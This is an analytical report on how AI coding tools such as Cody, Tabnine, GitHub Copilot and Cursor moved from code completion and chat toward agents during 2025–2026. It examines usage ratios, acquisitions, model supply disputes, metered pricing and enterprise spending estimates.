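In June 2025, Sourcegraph gave individual customers four weeks' notice that Cody's free and Pro plans would end on 23 July. *Changes to Cody Free, Pro, and Enterprise Starter plans* (Yap, 2025) also announced that the Enterprise Starter plan would no longer include Cody. Yap described the change as a simplification that would let the company focus on products developers were already succeeding with. Sourcegraph pointed individuals to Amp, its new agent. Enterprise customers kept Cody, and Sourcegraph promised to invest further in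 it.

Some customers wanted to keep paying for Cody. In *How about keeping both Amp and Cody*, a thread on Sourcegraph's forum, warrenhharding proposed Amp for complex tasks and Cody for simpler ones, and offered "a much higher fee" than the Pro plan cost. Sourcegraph's staff replied that they were firmly committed to Amp. The customer said he feared that using Amp as heavily as Cody would be unaffordable. He never mentioned wanting more control over what the tool did, which suggests that he made the offer because of Amp's price and not because he preferred a constrained tool.

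Sourcegraph was still selling Cody as part of an enterprise plan more than fifteen months after the individual plans ended, according to *Cody vs Tabnine* (2026) by DevTools Review, which checked the vendor's pages on 1 November 2026. Bundling probably makes Cody easier for Sourcegraph to keep, because enterprises that buy code search for its own sake pay for much of what Cody needs, and Sourcegraph doesn't have to win each user separately. It also means that sales of the plan don't show how many customers would buy Cody by itself. Cody's role in the plan is shrinking, since Sourcegraph is replacing its browser chat with another product, Deep Search, for customers who have Deep Search.

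### Tools without an agent in 2026

Until July 2026, Tabnine was the best counter-example to the general pattern. It began moving toward agents in 2025. That April it ended its free edition, citing its investment in "next-generation AI agents", and in November it launched agents that could plan, carry out and check multi-step tasks (Tabnine, 2025). But it kept selling a plan without them. In spring 2026, Tabnine's *Pricing* listed completions and chat for $20 a month less than the plan that added agents and a detailed map of the customer's systems.

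Both Tabnine plans offered the same choices about where to keep the code, including networks cut off from the internet, so customers who needed control of their data could have it with or without agents. Those who chose the cheaper plan must have done so to save money, because they had no use for the additions, or because they did not want agents. Tabnine's sales of each plan would show how many customers chose the cheaper one, but not which motive mattered most.

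Tricentis, which makes software-testing tools, bought Tabnine on 30 July to use its map of customers' systems in Tricentis's own testing agents. The announcement did not mention completions or chat (Tricentis, 2026). DevTools Review's *Tabnine vs Windsurf (Devin Desktop)* (2026), last checked against the vendors' pages on 1 December, reports that Tabnine has no public prices or sign-up and that only existing customers get support. A review by Verdent, another software vendor, describes both Tabnine plans as still on sale, so sales may have continued after the purchase.

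Other agent-free products are hard to find, partly because of how buyers' guides sort them. OpenChamber's *AI coding agents in 2026* (2026) covers 36 tools, all of them agents, interfaces to agents or builders of whole applications, but a guide to agents would leave out a pure suggestion tool. Many corporate buyers consult the categories of the research firm Gartner, whose *Tabnine* listing labels its old category "AI Code Assistants (Transitioning to Enterprise AI Coding Agents)". A company that sold only suggestions would soon have no obvious category to appear in.

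Most companies that had to pay for the computing behind free completion tools have withdrawn or restricted them. Tabnine and Sourcegraph ended their free plans, and AWS closed Q Developer's free plan to new users. Supermaven still offers free completion, but only to existing customers.

A tool that runs on the developer's own machine, as Kite did, avoids that cost and can last without revenue, but it still needs someone to maintain it. Kite released most of its code under a permissive licence, so anyone may use or modify that code, but the company no longer supports the software. OpenChamber reports that Continue, an open-source extension for code editors, is no longer actively maintained either. Developers can keep using such tools long after work on them stops, but this use is almost invisible because there are no sales figures and completions leave no explicit trace in public code.

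### Chatbots are a different case

General chatbots, which did not begin as coding products, are the most successful chat products that developers use for code. In JetBrains' January 2026 survey, more than a quarter of developers used ChatGPT for coding at work. People also use it for letters, homework and medical questions, so OpenAI would still sell it if programmers stopped using it. Its popularity is therefore poor evidence that a company could survive by selling a chat assistant made only for programmers.

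OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all sell coding agents alongside their chatbots. OpenAI has promoted Codex inside ChatGPT, and JetBrains lets developers run Codex in its editors with a ChatGPT subscription. A ChatGPT subscriber can therefore move from chat to an agent without buying anything new, and remains an OpenAI customer.

JetBrains kept the chat window of its AI Assistant but built Anthropic's Claude Agent and OpenAI's Codex into it. In the same survey, 9 percent of developers regularly used AI Assistant, 5 percent used Junie, and 11 percent used at least one of them. About 3 percent therefore used both, and 6 percent used AI Assistant without Junie. Some of those 6 percent may be running agents in the chat window, so they don't necessarily prefer a constrained assistant.

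Google made a similar change to Gemini Code Assist, its assistant for code editors. Developers could once call outside tools from the chat by typing @ and the tool's name. Google removed that method in October 2025 and replaced the tools with agent mode, according to its *Feature deprecations*.

The habit of using chat is therefore doing much better than separate chat products for programmers, most of whom already have a chatbot or an agent that will answer their questions.

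### How much of this agents caused

Agents clearly influenced which products the owners chose to keep. AWS, Sourcegraph and Tabnine each closed a product or a plan while directing customers, or their own investment, toward an agent. But those explanations come from companies that were selling the agents and had good reason to present the change as progress. Running costs may also have mattered. The Cody customer who offered to pay more wondered whether the product had cost too much to run, and a free or flat-rate plan loses money on a sufficiently heavy user. Sourcegraph did not mention costs in its announcement.

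The start-ups were sold for more varied reasons. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, a co-founder and several research leaders in a $2.4 billion deal, and Cognition bought the company days later, according to Nana Bianca's *Cognition, maker of the AI coding agent Devin, acquires Windsurf*. Competition for a small number of skilled people explains the Google deal better than customers' opinions of suggestion tools do. Anysphere bought Supermaven when Supermaven's founder wanted an editor, and Tricentis bought Tabnine for technology unrelated to code completion.

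The choice of products also affects the count. These seven are well known, so the count leaves out small suggestion tools that closed unnoticed, which makes the record look better than it was. The record looks worse than it was because the count also leaves out tools sold privately to companies without a public price list, as well as Copilot and Cursor, which have added agents and remain among the most widely used coding tools.

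Adding an agent did not keep a start-up independent either. Codeium changed hands eight months after it launched Cascade, and Tabnine less than nine months after it launched its agents. The loss of independence is therefore poor evidence that customers had turned away from suggestion-only or chat-only tools. The owners' later decisions about the products are more informative. Anysphere, Cognition and AWS all judged suggestions worth keeping, but none continued to sell them alone.

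## How GitHub Copilot and Cursor moved from suggestions to agents

GitHub Copilot and Cursor are the two largest products that began with suggestions. Both added agents early and still offer completion. In 2026 they lost share among developers anyway, and Cursor also lost its independence and was then renamed.

### From completion to background agents

| Stage | GitHub Copilot | Cursor |
|---|---|---|
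| Completion | June 2021 (preview) | By February 2024 |
| Chat | December 2023 | By 2024 |
| Edits across several files | October 2024 (preview) | 2024, release 0.37 |
| Supervised agent | February 2025 (preview) | Late 2024, release 0.43 |
| Background agent | May 2025 (preview) | May 2025, release 0.50 (preview) |

Copilot started as autocomplete in 2021, as Asplund notes in *Zach Lloyd, CEO of Warp, on the 3 phases of AI coding*. GitHub then added chat. When chat reached JetBrains' editors, it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and developers could add files to a question by hand. Multi-file editing let Copilot propose changes across files that the developer chose. Agent mode chose the files itself and could run commands. The cloud agent followed three months later.

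Cursor made the same change in smaller steps, most of which removed a decision developers used to make. Release 0.37 introduced Composer, an experimental feature for editing several files at once, according to Cursor's *Changelog*. In release 0.43, Composer gained an early agent that could choose its own context and use the terminal, according to Cursor's *New Composer UI, Agent, Commit Messages*. Robbes and colleagues date Cursor's first agent-like functions slightly later, to 2025.

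Cursor 0.44 added a "Yolo mode" in which the agent ran terminal commands without asking. In release 0.46 the agent became the default, so developers no longer had to choose between chat, Composer and agent, according to Cursor's *Agent is ready and UI refresh*. Sacra's *Cursor Shifts to Agentic IDE* dates that change to February 2025. The agent still stopped after 25 tool calls and waited for the developer to press "continue".

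Cursor previewed its first background agent in May 2025, with release 0.50, and opened it to all users in version 1.0, which Toolkitly's *Cursor AI Insights* dates to 4 June. A release the next month removed Manual mode from the chat, according to Cursor Fan (2025), an unofficial copy of the changelog. The same release required developers to list the commands the agent could run automatically, rather than those it could not, so any unlisted command would wait for approval.

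### What the Tab-to-agent ratio shows

Michael Truell, Cursor's co-founder and chief executive, published usage figures in *The Third Era of AI Software Development*, a February 2026 post. According to InfoQ (2026), Cursor had 2.5 times as many users of Tab, its completion feature, as agent users in March 2025. By February 2026, it had twice as many agent users as Tab users. Agent use had grown more than 15-fold in a year, and background agents had created 35 percent of the pull requests that Cursor merged into its own code. Wallstreetcn's *"AI Programming Star" Cursor CEO* (2026) also reports Truell as saying that many users had stopped pressing the Tab key.

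It is tempting to conclude that completion lost most of its users, but a ratio can reverse while both groups grow. The number of Tab users per agent user fell from 2.5 to 0.5, a factor of five. So the number of Tab users fell only if the number of agent users grew less than fivefold. Suppose Cursor had 500,000 Tab users and 200,000 agent users in March 2025:

| Growth in agent users | Agent users in February 2026 | Tab users in February 2026 | Change in Tab users |
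|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 600,000 | 300,000 | Down 40% |
| 5-fold | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | None |
| 15-fold | 3,000,000 | 1,500,000 | Up 200% |

All three rows fit the published ratio. The 15-fold figure doesn't show that the last row is correct, because it refers to agent use, which also rises when the same people give agents more work. In the first row, use would have grown 15-fold if each agent user gave agents five times as much work as before.

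The share of Cursor's users who used Tab completion fell, assuming everyone counted used Tab, an agent or both. In March 2025, at least 71 percent used Tab, since Tab users would make up 2.5 of every 3.5 people even if no one used both. By February 2026, the share was between 33 percent, if no one used both, and 50 percent, if every Tab user also used an agent.

These limits also constrain the absolute number of Tab users. It must have fallen if Cursor's total user base grew by less than about 40 percent over the period, and risen if the base more than tripled. For growth between those points, the direction depends on how many people used both Tab and agents. Contrary Research puts Cursor at more than a million daily users in December 2025. If Truell's ratio holds for daily users, a base of one million implies that between 333,000 and 500,000 people were still using Tab every day.

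There is some doubt about whether Cursor counted users or requests. Blockchain.News' *Cursor Usage Shift* (2026) reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described Truell's chart as a ratio of Tab requests to agent requests. But Tab completion runs repeatedly while a developer types, so agent requests would be unlikely to outnumber Tab requests two to one. Cursor more plausibly counted users, which is also InfoQ's reading.

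The reversal may also reflect more than developers' preferences. Cursor had made the agent the default a month before the March 2025 baseline and kept redesigning the product around it. The new default can't have caused the reversal by itself, because Tab users still outnumbered agent users after the change. Models also improved. In *Cursor's Third Era*, a Latent Space podcast interview with two Cursor employees, one of them, Jonas, said recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI had brought step changes in how well an agent could work out details alone.

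The 35 percent figure comes from a company that builds background agents and has strong reason to use them. It counts pull requests, which can range from one line to thousands. The other 65 percent may also include code written by agents, because it would include pull requests that developers opened themselves after supervising an agent in the editor.

### An editor that opens on agents

Cursor redesigned its product around this shift in usage with Cursor 3, released on 2 April 2026 according to SiliconANGLE's *Cursor refreshes its vibe coding platform with focus on AI agents* (2026). Earlier versions were a modified copy of Microsoft's VS Code editor, with files at the center of the interface. Cursor built the new interface from scratch around several agents working at once, though InfoQ notes that users can return to the full editor at any time. ForkLog describes a sidebar for following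 agents on the developer's machine or in the cloud, with demonstrations and screenshots of their work. At launch, Cursor said the product was made for a world "where all code is written by agents", but promised to keep the depth of a development environment.

Cursor went further in the web version, removing a panel for viewing and editing files that had been there during internal testing. Jonas told Latent Space that without the panel, people would naturally delegate more to the agent and get used to it, which the team considered valuable. A developer on the web who wanted to change one word had to ask the agent or edit the pull request on GitHub. Jonas also said that Cursor as a whole should offer every level of control, and that the company might bring the panel back.

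This is direct evidence that a vendor's design choices can increase the use of agents. Some people who delegate in Cursor's web version might have edited the file themselves if they could.

A few months earlier, in December 2025, Truell had sounded more cautious. He warned that "vibe coding", in which people build software with AI without examining the code, creates "shaky foundations" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Cursor CEO warns vibe coding builds ‘shaky foundations’*). His warning is compatible with selling agents as long as someone reviews their work, but review gets harder as the number of agents grows. *Introducing Projects*, by Robbins and Lindh, describes a feature Cursor launched in September 2026 in which one coordinating agent can delegate to thousands of others and keep track of a project for months.

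### A minority of users does most of the agent work

Cursor's customers have taken up agents unevenly, according to its own records. Over a four-week period, the most engaged 10 percent of users consumed nearly two-thirds of all tokens, which works out to roughly 17 times as many per person as the other 90 percent. Part of the 15-fold growth in agent use could therefore have come from a fairly small group, which is another reason not to treat it as growth in users.

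Heavy users are also more likely to run several agents at once. In the most engaged group, 86.6 percent had started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2 percent of users between the 50th and 90th percentiles. On 29 June 2026, 81 percent of power users used subagents, which are agents that another agent starts, compared with 15 percent of that middle band. Gergely Orosz reports in *The Pulse*, based on Cursor's data, that the median developer generates about 700 lines of code a week with the tool, while a developer at the 90th percentile generates about 9,000.

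The typical Cursor user in 2026 therefore doesn't run many agents. But Cursor groups these users by tokens used in the agent panel, so the figures can't show whether light users of agents use completion heavily or just use the product less.

Background agents also get more done when a person keeps returning to them. In June 2026, about a third of one-turn conversations with Cursor's cloud agents led to a pull request, and 67 percent of those pull requests were later merged. Among conversations of 12 turns or more, over four in five led to a pull request, and 59 percent of those were merged. That is about 22 merged pull requests per hundred one-turn conversations and at least 47 per hundred of the longer ones. The extra turns may not have caused the difference, because people may persist more with the tasks that matter most to them. Still, much of the successful work in Cursor's most autonomous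 product involves repeated human instruction.

### Completion became a feature with a smaller sign

Cursor kept improving code completion after it added an agent. Cursor reported that a newer Tab model made 21 percent fewer suggestions and had a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. If developers kept working at the same pace, they accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01) with fewer interruptions.

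Judging by the plan descriptions in ChangeRadar's *Cursor*, every Cursor plan in September 2026 included both code completion and an agent. The free plan limited completions and agent requests, and the paid plans built on it. Developers could choose to use only Tab, Cursor's completion feature, but could not buy it separately.

Cursor had made code completion much less prominent in its marketing. In March 2026, Tab, its completion feature, still had its own entry in the product menu on Cursor's website. By early November Cursor had removed that entry, and the home page, titled *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, presented Cursor as "your coding agent". This doesn't affect existing Tab users, but a new customer could now choose Cursor without learning that it completes code.

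Copilot has also kept completion, but the number of people who use the feature is less clear. Microsoft told investors in July 2025 that Copilot had reached 20 million users, a cumulative total that includes people who tried it and left. In January 2026 it reported 4.7 million paying subscribers, 75 percent more than a year earlier. Neither figure is split between completion and agent use, so there is no Copilot equivalent of Truell's ratio.

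### Why Copilot lost share after adding agents

In JetBrains' two surveys of 2026, Copilot's share of professional developers fell from 29 to 21 percent in about half a year.

A late start is a poor explanation for why Claude Code overtook Copilot. GitHub previewed agent mode in February 2025, the same month that Anthropic previewed Claude Code, so Copilot had an agent throughout the period in which it lost the lead.

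A better explanation is that having an agent stopped setting a product apart. A completion tool competes on speed, fit with the editor, and the accuracy of its suggestions. Once developers hand over whole tasks, they compare how well each agent finishes them, and an established place in the editor counts for less. In a blog post, the developer Changkun described starting to compare Cursor with Claude, Copilot and other agents after Cursor 3 moved the main interaction from the editor to chat. One post is not enough to tell how common that reaction was, but it illustrates how adding autonomy can expose a product to more rivals.

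Some Copilot users may also have been unable to use its agents, since employers can keep both the cloud agent and agent mode switched off. Employees in that position who want an agent may look elsewhere, even though Copilot has one. Nobody has published how many Copilot licences have such restrictions.

Part of the fall in Copilot's share may come from how surveys measure use, since a developer who runs Anthropic's agent inside Copilot might report using Claude Code, Copilot or both. Prices may also have mattered. Cursor's share fell too, even though Cursor had reorganised its whole interface around agents. If a lack of autonomy had been Copilot's main problem, Cursor should have done better.

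### Cursor's new owner and its model supply

Agents made Cursor more dependent on its competitors. Cursor trains its own model for Tab, but its agent relied heavily on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell the competing agents Codex and Claude Code. As those agents improved, Cursor had a greater need for models that a rival could not withdraw.

Cursor began building its own models. In October 2025 it released Composer, an agent model named after its earlier editing feature, to compete with OpenAI's and Anthropic's products, according to Bloomberg's *AI Coding Leader Cursor Says New Agent Fields Tougher Tasks* (2025). *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that a later version, Composer 2.5, was still built on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. Moonshot publishes that model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so Cursor can run and modify its own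 copy, which is safer than depending on a contract for access.

SpaceX offered Cursor much larger computing resources. SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, announced in April that it had the right to buy Cursor. In June it decided to buy it for $60 billion, and WTOP (2026) reported that Cursor's reach among expert software engineers was probably part of the attraction. The purchase closed on 14 August, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*. Channel Insider's *SpaceX Completes $60 Billion Acquisition of AI Coding Startup Cursor* reports that Cursor said it would gain access to the world's largest fleet of AI chips and could build stronger models that cost less to run. The two companies had already worked together on the models Grok 4.5 and 4.6.

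The sale to SpaceX reduced one of Cursor's dependencies but immediately put its supply of OpenAI models at risk. On 28 August, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop providing models to Cursor, with a proposed shutoff date of 12 November. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. Its agreement with Cursor gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI also said it would not provide any new models to Cursor before the shutoff.

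The cut-off never took effect. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived, and that the companies announced a new agreement on 2 December. A Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026), confirms the reversal. SpaceX had renamed Cursor "Grok Build" the same week. The product now offers the whole GPT-6 family, under stronger protections on how SpaceX and its customers may use the models' output.

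The damage would probably have been limited even without a new agreement. Truell, who had an interest in making the loss look small, said that OpenAI's models handled only 5 percent of Cursor's AI traffic (Hart, 2026, *cursor openai termination ends ide support november 12*). Developers could also have kept using OpenAI's models in the editor by paying OpenAI directly. Losing future models would have mattered more, because a product that offers a choice of agents looks worse each time a strong new model appears only elsewhere.

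Copilot also relies on outside models, but Microsoft, which has owned GitHub since 2018, can fund it from its other businesses. Cursor had to raise money or find a buyer to get comparable backing.

### Whether agents protected either product

Adding agents did not protect Copilot's or Cursor's share of developers or keep Cursor independent, but it may have raised Cursor's sale price and helped its product survive. SpaceX paid $60 billion for Cursor's maker, whose chief executive had spent the year describing the move from completion to fleets of agents. A completion-only product seems very unlikely to have sold for that much. The companies behind Supermaven and Tabnine, which also started in code completion, were absorbed by other firms, and their products closed to new customers. Cursor's product is still on sale under another name, with its editor and completion intact.

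Comparing Cursor with Supermaven is a weak test because Cursor was already far larger when it added its agent, and popularity attracts both buyers and computing power. Copilot is also a weak test, since Microsoft could have kept selling a completion-only version for years. We therefore can't tell from either product's history how it would have done without agents. Cursor and Copilot did add agents at nearly the same time as their rivals, and still lost developers to the companies that make the underlying models.

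## Prices, spending and whether buyers pay extra for control

Coding agents use far more computing than suggestion tools, and they now take most of the money that companies spend on AI coding. This doesn't establish that agents are more profitable or that buyers no longer care much about control. Measuring cost requires token counts and prices per token. Measuring profit requires each product's revenue and running costs, and vendors rarely publish running costs. Measuring how much buyers value control requires the prices of two tools that differ only in how many decisions they leave to the developer.

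Ordinary prices can mislead about whether buyers value control. Suppose a buyer would pay $35 a month more for an agent than for a suggestion tool because the agent gets more done, but would also pay $5 a month to keep making each decision. The agent is then worth $30 a month more to this buyer. If the vendor charges that much more and the buyer pays it, the prices seem to show that people will pay $30 to give up control, when this buyer would actually pay $5 to keep it.

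Differences in running costs can also hide buyers' preferences about control. If the agent costs $30 more to run, vendors in close competition will charge about $30 more for it, whatever buyers prefer. The control premium therefore applies only to tools of equal capability and running cost.

### Copilot's switch to metered billing

GitHub Copilot is the best evidence on costs, because GitHub sells suggestions, chat and agents in one plan but charges for them differently. The first step toward this pricing came in June 2025, when GitHub began enforcing a monthly allowance of "premium requests" for its more advanced models, while chat and agent mode stayed unlimited on two included models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. GitHub later said that under this system a quick chat question and an agent session lasting several hours could cost a user the same amount. GitHub had absorbed much of the difference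 in running costs and said it could not keep doing so.

It announced the second step on 27 April 2026, according to Foley (2026), in *GitHub Copilot to Move to Usage-Based Pricing in June*. From 1 June:

- Plan prices stayed the same.
- Credits worth $0.01 each replaced premium requests.
- Chat and agents began to use up credits according to the tokens they consumed, at a published rate for each model.
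- Completions and next-edit suggestions used no credits and stayed unlimited on paid plans.
- Developers who ran out could no longer continue on a cheaper model. They had to buy more credits, upgrade or wait for the next month.

At first, each plan's credits matched its price. GitHub has since added a "flex allotment" to individual plans, which it can adjust as model costs change, according to GitHub's *Usage-based billing for individuals*. Companies received extra credits for the first three months only. When those ended on 1 September, included usage fell from $30 to $19 per Business seat and from $70 to $39 per Enterprise seat, according to DevTools Review's *GitHub Copilot's Included Credits Drop on 1 September 2026* (2026).

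| Copilot plan | Price per month | Included credits | Suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | A limited allowance | 2,000 completions |
| Pro | $10 | $15 | Unlimited |
| Pro+ | $39 | $70 | Unlimited |
| Max | $100 | $200 | Unlimited |
| Business | $19 per user | $19 per user | Unlimited |
| Enterprise | $39 per user | $39 per user | Unlimited |

GitHub added agents to Copilot without raising the price of a seat, and later raised the price of heavy use. When the Enterprise plan launched, before Copilot had agents, it cost $39 and the individual plan cost $10, according to Thurrott's *GitHub Copilot Enterprise is Now Available*.

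A year earlier, Cursor and Devin had moved toward charging by usage. In April 2025 Cognition cut Devin's entry price from $500 a month to $20, which bought only a limited amount of metered work. In June 2025 Cursor replaced the 500 fast requests in its $20 plan with an allowance of model usage priced in dollars. It apologised the next month and offered refunds to customers who had received unexpected charges.

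### A month's bill

A developer who uses only suggestions pays $10 a month for Copilot Pro, or nothing if 2,000 completions are enough. An agent user's bill depends on which model they use and how much text it reads.

Suppose an agent session takes 40 model calls. The first call sends 20,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each later call adds 2,000 tokens of tool output and earlier replies. The model writes 500 tokens per call. Because every call includes the whole session so far, the provider caches (stores) the text and charges less to read it again. GitHub's *How model pricing works* gives these rates for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-priced model from Anthropic:

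| Type of token | Tokens in the session | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text, stored in the cache | 98,000 | $2.50 | $0.25 |
| Text read again from the cache | 2,262,000 | $0.10 | $0.23 |
| Text the model writes | 20,000 | $10.00 | $0.20 |
| Total | 2,380,000 | | $0.67 |

A chat question that sends 5,000 tokens and gets 800 back would cost about 2 cents with the same model, so the session costs as much as 37 questions. Three sessions on each of 20 working days would produce these bills:

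| Use in a month | Model | Usage at list prices | Cheapest plan | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions only | Not applicable | $0 | Pro | $10 |
| 400 chat questions | Sonnet 5.5 | $7.20 | Pro | $10 |
| 60 agent sessions | Haiku 5.5 | $2.69 | Pro | $10 |
| 60 agent sessions | Sonnet 5.5 | $40.27 | Pro, plus extra credits | $35.27 |
| 60 agent sessions | Fable 5.2 | $133.94 | Max | $100 |

A subscriber who runs an agent on Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheapest current model, pays the same $10 as one who only accepts suggestions. The same number of tokens costs about 50 times as much on Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable generally available model.

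These are probably cheap sessions. Cursor publishes each model's average cost per task on its own benchmark, calculated from list prices and the tokens used. In November 2026 the averages were $0.31 with Haiku 5.5, $1.41 with Sonnet 5.5 and $10.51 with Fable 5.2. The average Fable task therefore cost more than a month of Copilot Pro. Sixty such tasks would cost $630.60, and even on the Max plan the developer would pay $530.60.

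The comparison with the $10 plan shows how much the tools differ in their use of computing, but a benchmark task isn't a typical request, and a month of suggestions doesn't do the same work as one agent task. Paying more per task also doesn't reliably produce a better result. In Cursor's test, Fable 5.2 scored 56.5 percent and Haiku 5.5 scored 37.5 percent, but Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 63.7 percent at $6.54 per task.

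GitHub lets Business customers pool their credits, so employees who use only suggestions can reduce what the company pays for those who use the agent. If a team has one person who uses only suggestions and one who uses the agent with Sonnet 5.5 as above, their two seats cost $38 and include $38 of credits. The team then pays $2.27 for extra usage, or $40.27 in total. The agent user alone would also have cost $40.27. Because the second seat added nothing to the bill, its $19 price is very weak evidence of what the company would pay for suggestions.

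### Why suggestions use no credits

GitHub might exempt suggestions from metering because they cost little to run, because developers wouldn't pay much for them, or because they keep people subscribed to a bundle through which GitHub also sells agents.

The low cost is plausible. If each completion uses 3,000 input tokens and 30 output tokens, 8,000 completions a month would cost about $2.50 with GPT-6 Luna, one of the cheapest models on GitHub's list, and about $50 with Sonnet 5.5. Suggestions are cheap mainly because small, specialised models can produce them. GitHub doesn't publish what its own completion models cost, but the cap on its free plan suggests that the cost isn't negligible.

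There is less support for the idea that developers don't value suggestions. GitHub charged $10 a month for Copilot when it did little except complete code, and between a third and a half of Cursor's users still used completion in February 2026. Kite's users would not pay, but Kite gave most of its functions away. An extra completion is free on an unlimited plan, but the feature can still be valuable to users, and a developer who wouldn't pay for one more suggestion might still cancel the plan if all suggestions were removed.

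Free completions could also pay for themselves by leading developers to the agent. A developer who has run out of credits still gets completions with the subscription, and GitHub prompts people to upgrade as they approach their limits. This explanation fits Supermaven's free completion for users of other editors less well, because it did not bring them into Cursor's editor.

GitHub probably doesn't meter suggestions mainly because they cost little to provide, and buyers can't get them separately from GitHub because it sells them in a bundle. Neither reason concerns whether buyers value control. If GitHub began charging for suggestions, the number of developers who kept using them would show how much developers value them.

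### Whether metering sent developers back to suggestions

Since June 2026, Copilot subscribers have had a financial reason to use suggestions more and agents less, especially near the end of the month. *Combien coûte l'IA ?*, an article on the French developer site Developpez.com, reports that some users said they had used a month's credits in a day. These complaints show that metering affected heavy users, but not what those users did next. A developer who runs out of credits can pay more, choose a cheaper model or switch to another company's agent.

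Copilot's change to metering on 1 June may have contributed to its loss of share between JetBrains' two 2026 surveys. But Cursor also lost share without making a similar change on that date, and some of Copilot's losses may have come before then.

GitHub has the records to test whether metering pushes people back to suggestions. It left annual Pro and Pro+ subscribers on the old request system until their plans expired. It could therefore compare their use of agents and suggestions with that of monthly subscribers before and after 1 June. The comparison would be imperfect because GitHub also raised the number of requests that each model used up on annual plans. GitHub could also examine the effect of the cut in companies' credits on 1 September. If metering does push people back, accepted suggestions per developer should have risen most in companies that had been using up their promotional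 credits.

Metered pricing has not stopped agent use from growing elsewhere. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a venture capital firm's annual report on corporate AI, includes data from OpenRouter, a service that sells access to hundreds of models by the token. Agents' token use there overtook human-driven use in early February and then grew 37-fold, while human-driven use grew fivefold. By the time of the report, agents accounted for 80 percent of all tokens on the service. These figures cover much more than coding, however, and token use can grow much faster than the number of users.

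Metering may have led some Copilot users to choose a different model or product. A general return to suggestions seems unlikely, but only usage records from before and after metering began could rule it out.

### What companies spend on each kind of tool

Menlo Ventures estimates that companies were spending on AI coding at an annual rate of $34.0 billion by September 2026, making it the largest category of AI application. In *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*, Rojas (2026) attributes $24.0 billion of that to Claude Code and Codex, up from about $1 billion a year earlier. Rojas attributes another $10.1 billion to independent companies, led by Cursor, Cognition and Factory, along with makers of app builders such as Lovable.

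Menlo describes that $10 billion as the rest of the coding market, which would also include established software companies such as Microsoft. It puts the established companies' share of the market at 4 percent, or about $1.4 billion. That is consistent with Copilot's subscriber count. Microsoft reported 4.7 million paying subscribers in January, who would bring in $0.6 billion to $2.2 billion a year at $10 to $39 a month each, before any extra credits.

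Menlo combined a survey with its own model of vendors' revenue. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed nearly 400 decision-makers at US companies from 8 to 26 September, according to 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*. A survey of US companies could not produce a worldwide total on its own, so the estimate depends heavily on the revenue model. Menlo discloses that it is an investor in Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, so it has an interest in showing a large market that Anthropic leads.

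The $34.0 billion is also an annual rate, which extends the recent pace of spending over a full year. Because the market is growing so fast, that rate is much higher than what companies paid over the past year. Menlo reports 7.7-fold growth, so the rate a year earlier was about $4.4 billion. If spending grew by the same percentage every month, companies paid roughly $16 billion over those twelve months. SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026) treats Menlo's total for all corporate AI, $176.8 billion, as the amount companies will spend in 2026, which overstates that spending for the same reason.

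Menlo's previous edition, *2025* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), separated code completion from agents. It estimated that companies spent $4.0 billion on AI coding that year, including $2.3 billion on completion. That left about $1.7 billion for code agents, app builders and anything else in the category. The AI Daily Brief's *Why the Top 5% of Business AI Users Are Getting 10x* reports that spending on code agents grew 36.7-fold.

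Completion's share of spending has therefore fallen sharply, from 58 percent in the 2025 estimate to less than 30 percent in the 2026 estimate. Claude Code and Codex make up 70 percent of the 2026 estimate, and much of the rest goes to other agents and app builders. The amount spent on completion may still have grown. For example, 10 percent of the 2026 market would be $3.4 billion, more than was spent on completion in 2025.

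Even the 2025 split is less precise than it looks, because Copilot and Cursor both sold completion and agents for one fee that year. Tully and colleagues explain that they sorted companies by sector, type and sales method, but this doesn't determine how to divide a single subscription between completion and agents.

a16z's *Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race*, a survey-based report from another venture firm, finds instead that GitHub Copilot is still the leading coding tool in large companies. Both findings can be true if a16z's ranking reflects how many companies use a product, because Menlo's reflects how much they spend. For example, a company might pay $19 a month each for 100 Copilot seats and $200 a month each for 20 heavy users of Claude Code. Copilot would have five times as many users, but the company would spend $4,000 a month on Claude Code and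 $1,900 on Copilot.

AI spending is concentrated among a small group of very heavy spenders, who pull up the average. According to SaaStr, the average company in Menlo's survey spent about 2.5 times what it had planned to on AI, while the median company spent about 1.2 times its plan. Use of Cursor is similarly concentrated. A typical buyer may still spend modestly on agents.

Menlo found that 55 percent of the additional AI spending came from new budgets and only 22 percent from software budgets. These figures cover all corporate AI, but if coding is similar, revenue from agents could have grown several times over without many companies cancelling cheaper suggestion tools.

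Estimates of the whole AI market vary widely, which is another reason to be cautious about exact numbers. Dubach's *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* compares four totals for 2025, ranging from Menlo's $37 billion to Gartner's $1.478 trillion. They differ mostly because they include different things. Menlo's coding estimate covers a narrower market, and the growth of Claude Code and Codex is too large for a moderate error to reverse. The exact share for each kind of tool is much less certain.

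### Whether agents earn more profit

Agents bring in more revenue, but for a time they made Copilot less profitable because GitHub charged a flat fee, so each additional agent session added costs but no revenue. GitHub said it had absorbed these rising costs. Rob Sanfilippo, an analyst at the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft, told Foley that flat per-user licences could not sustain this amount of use.

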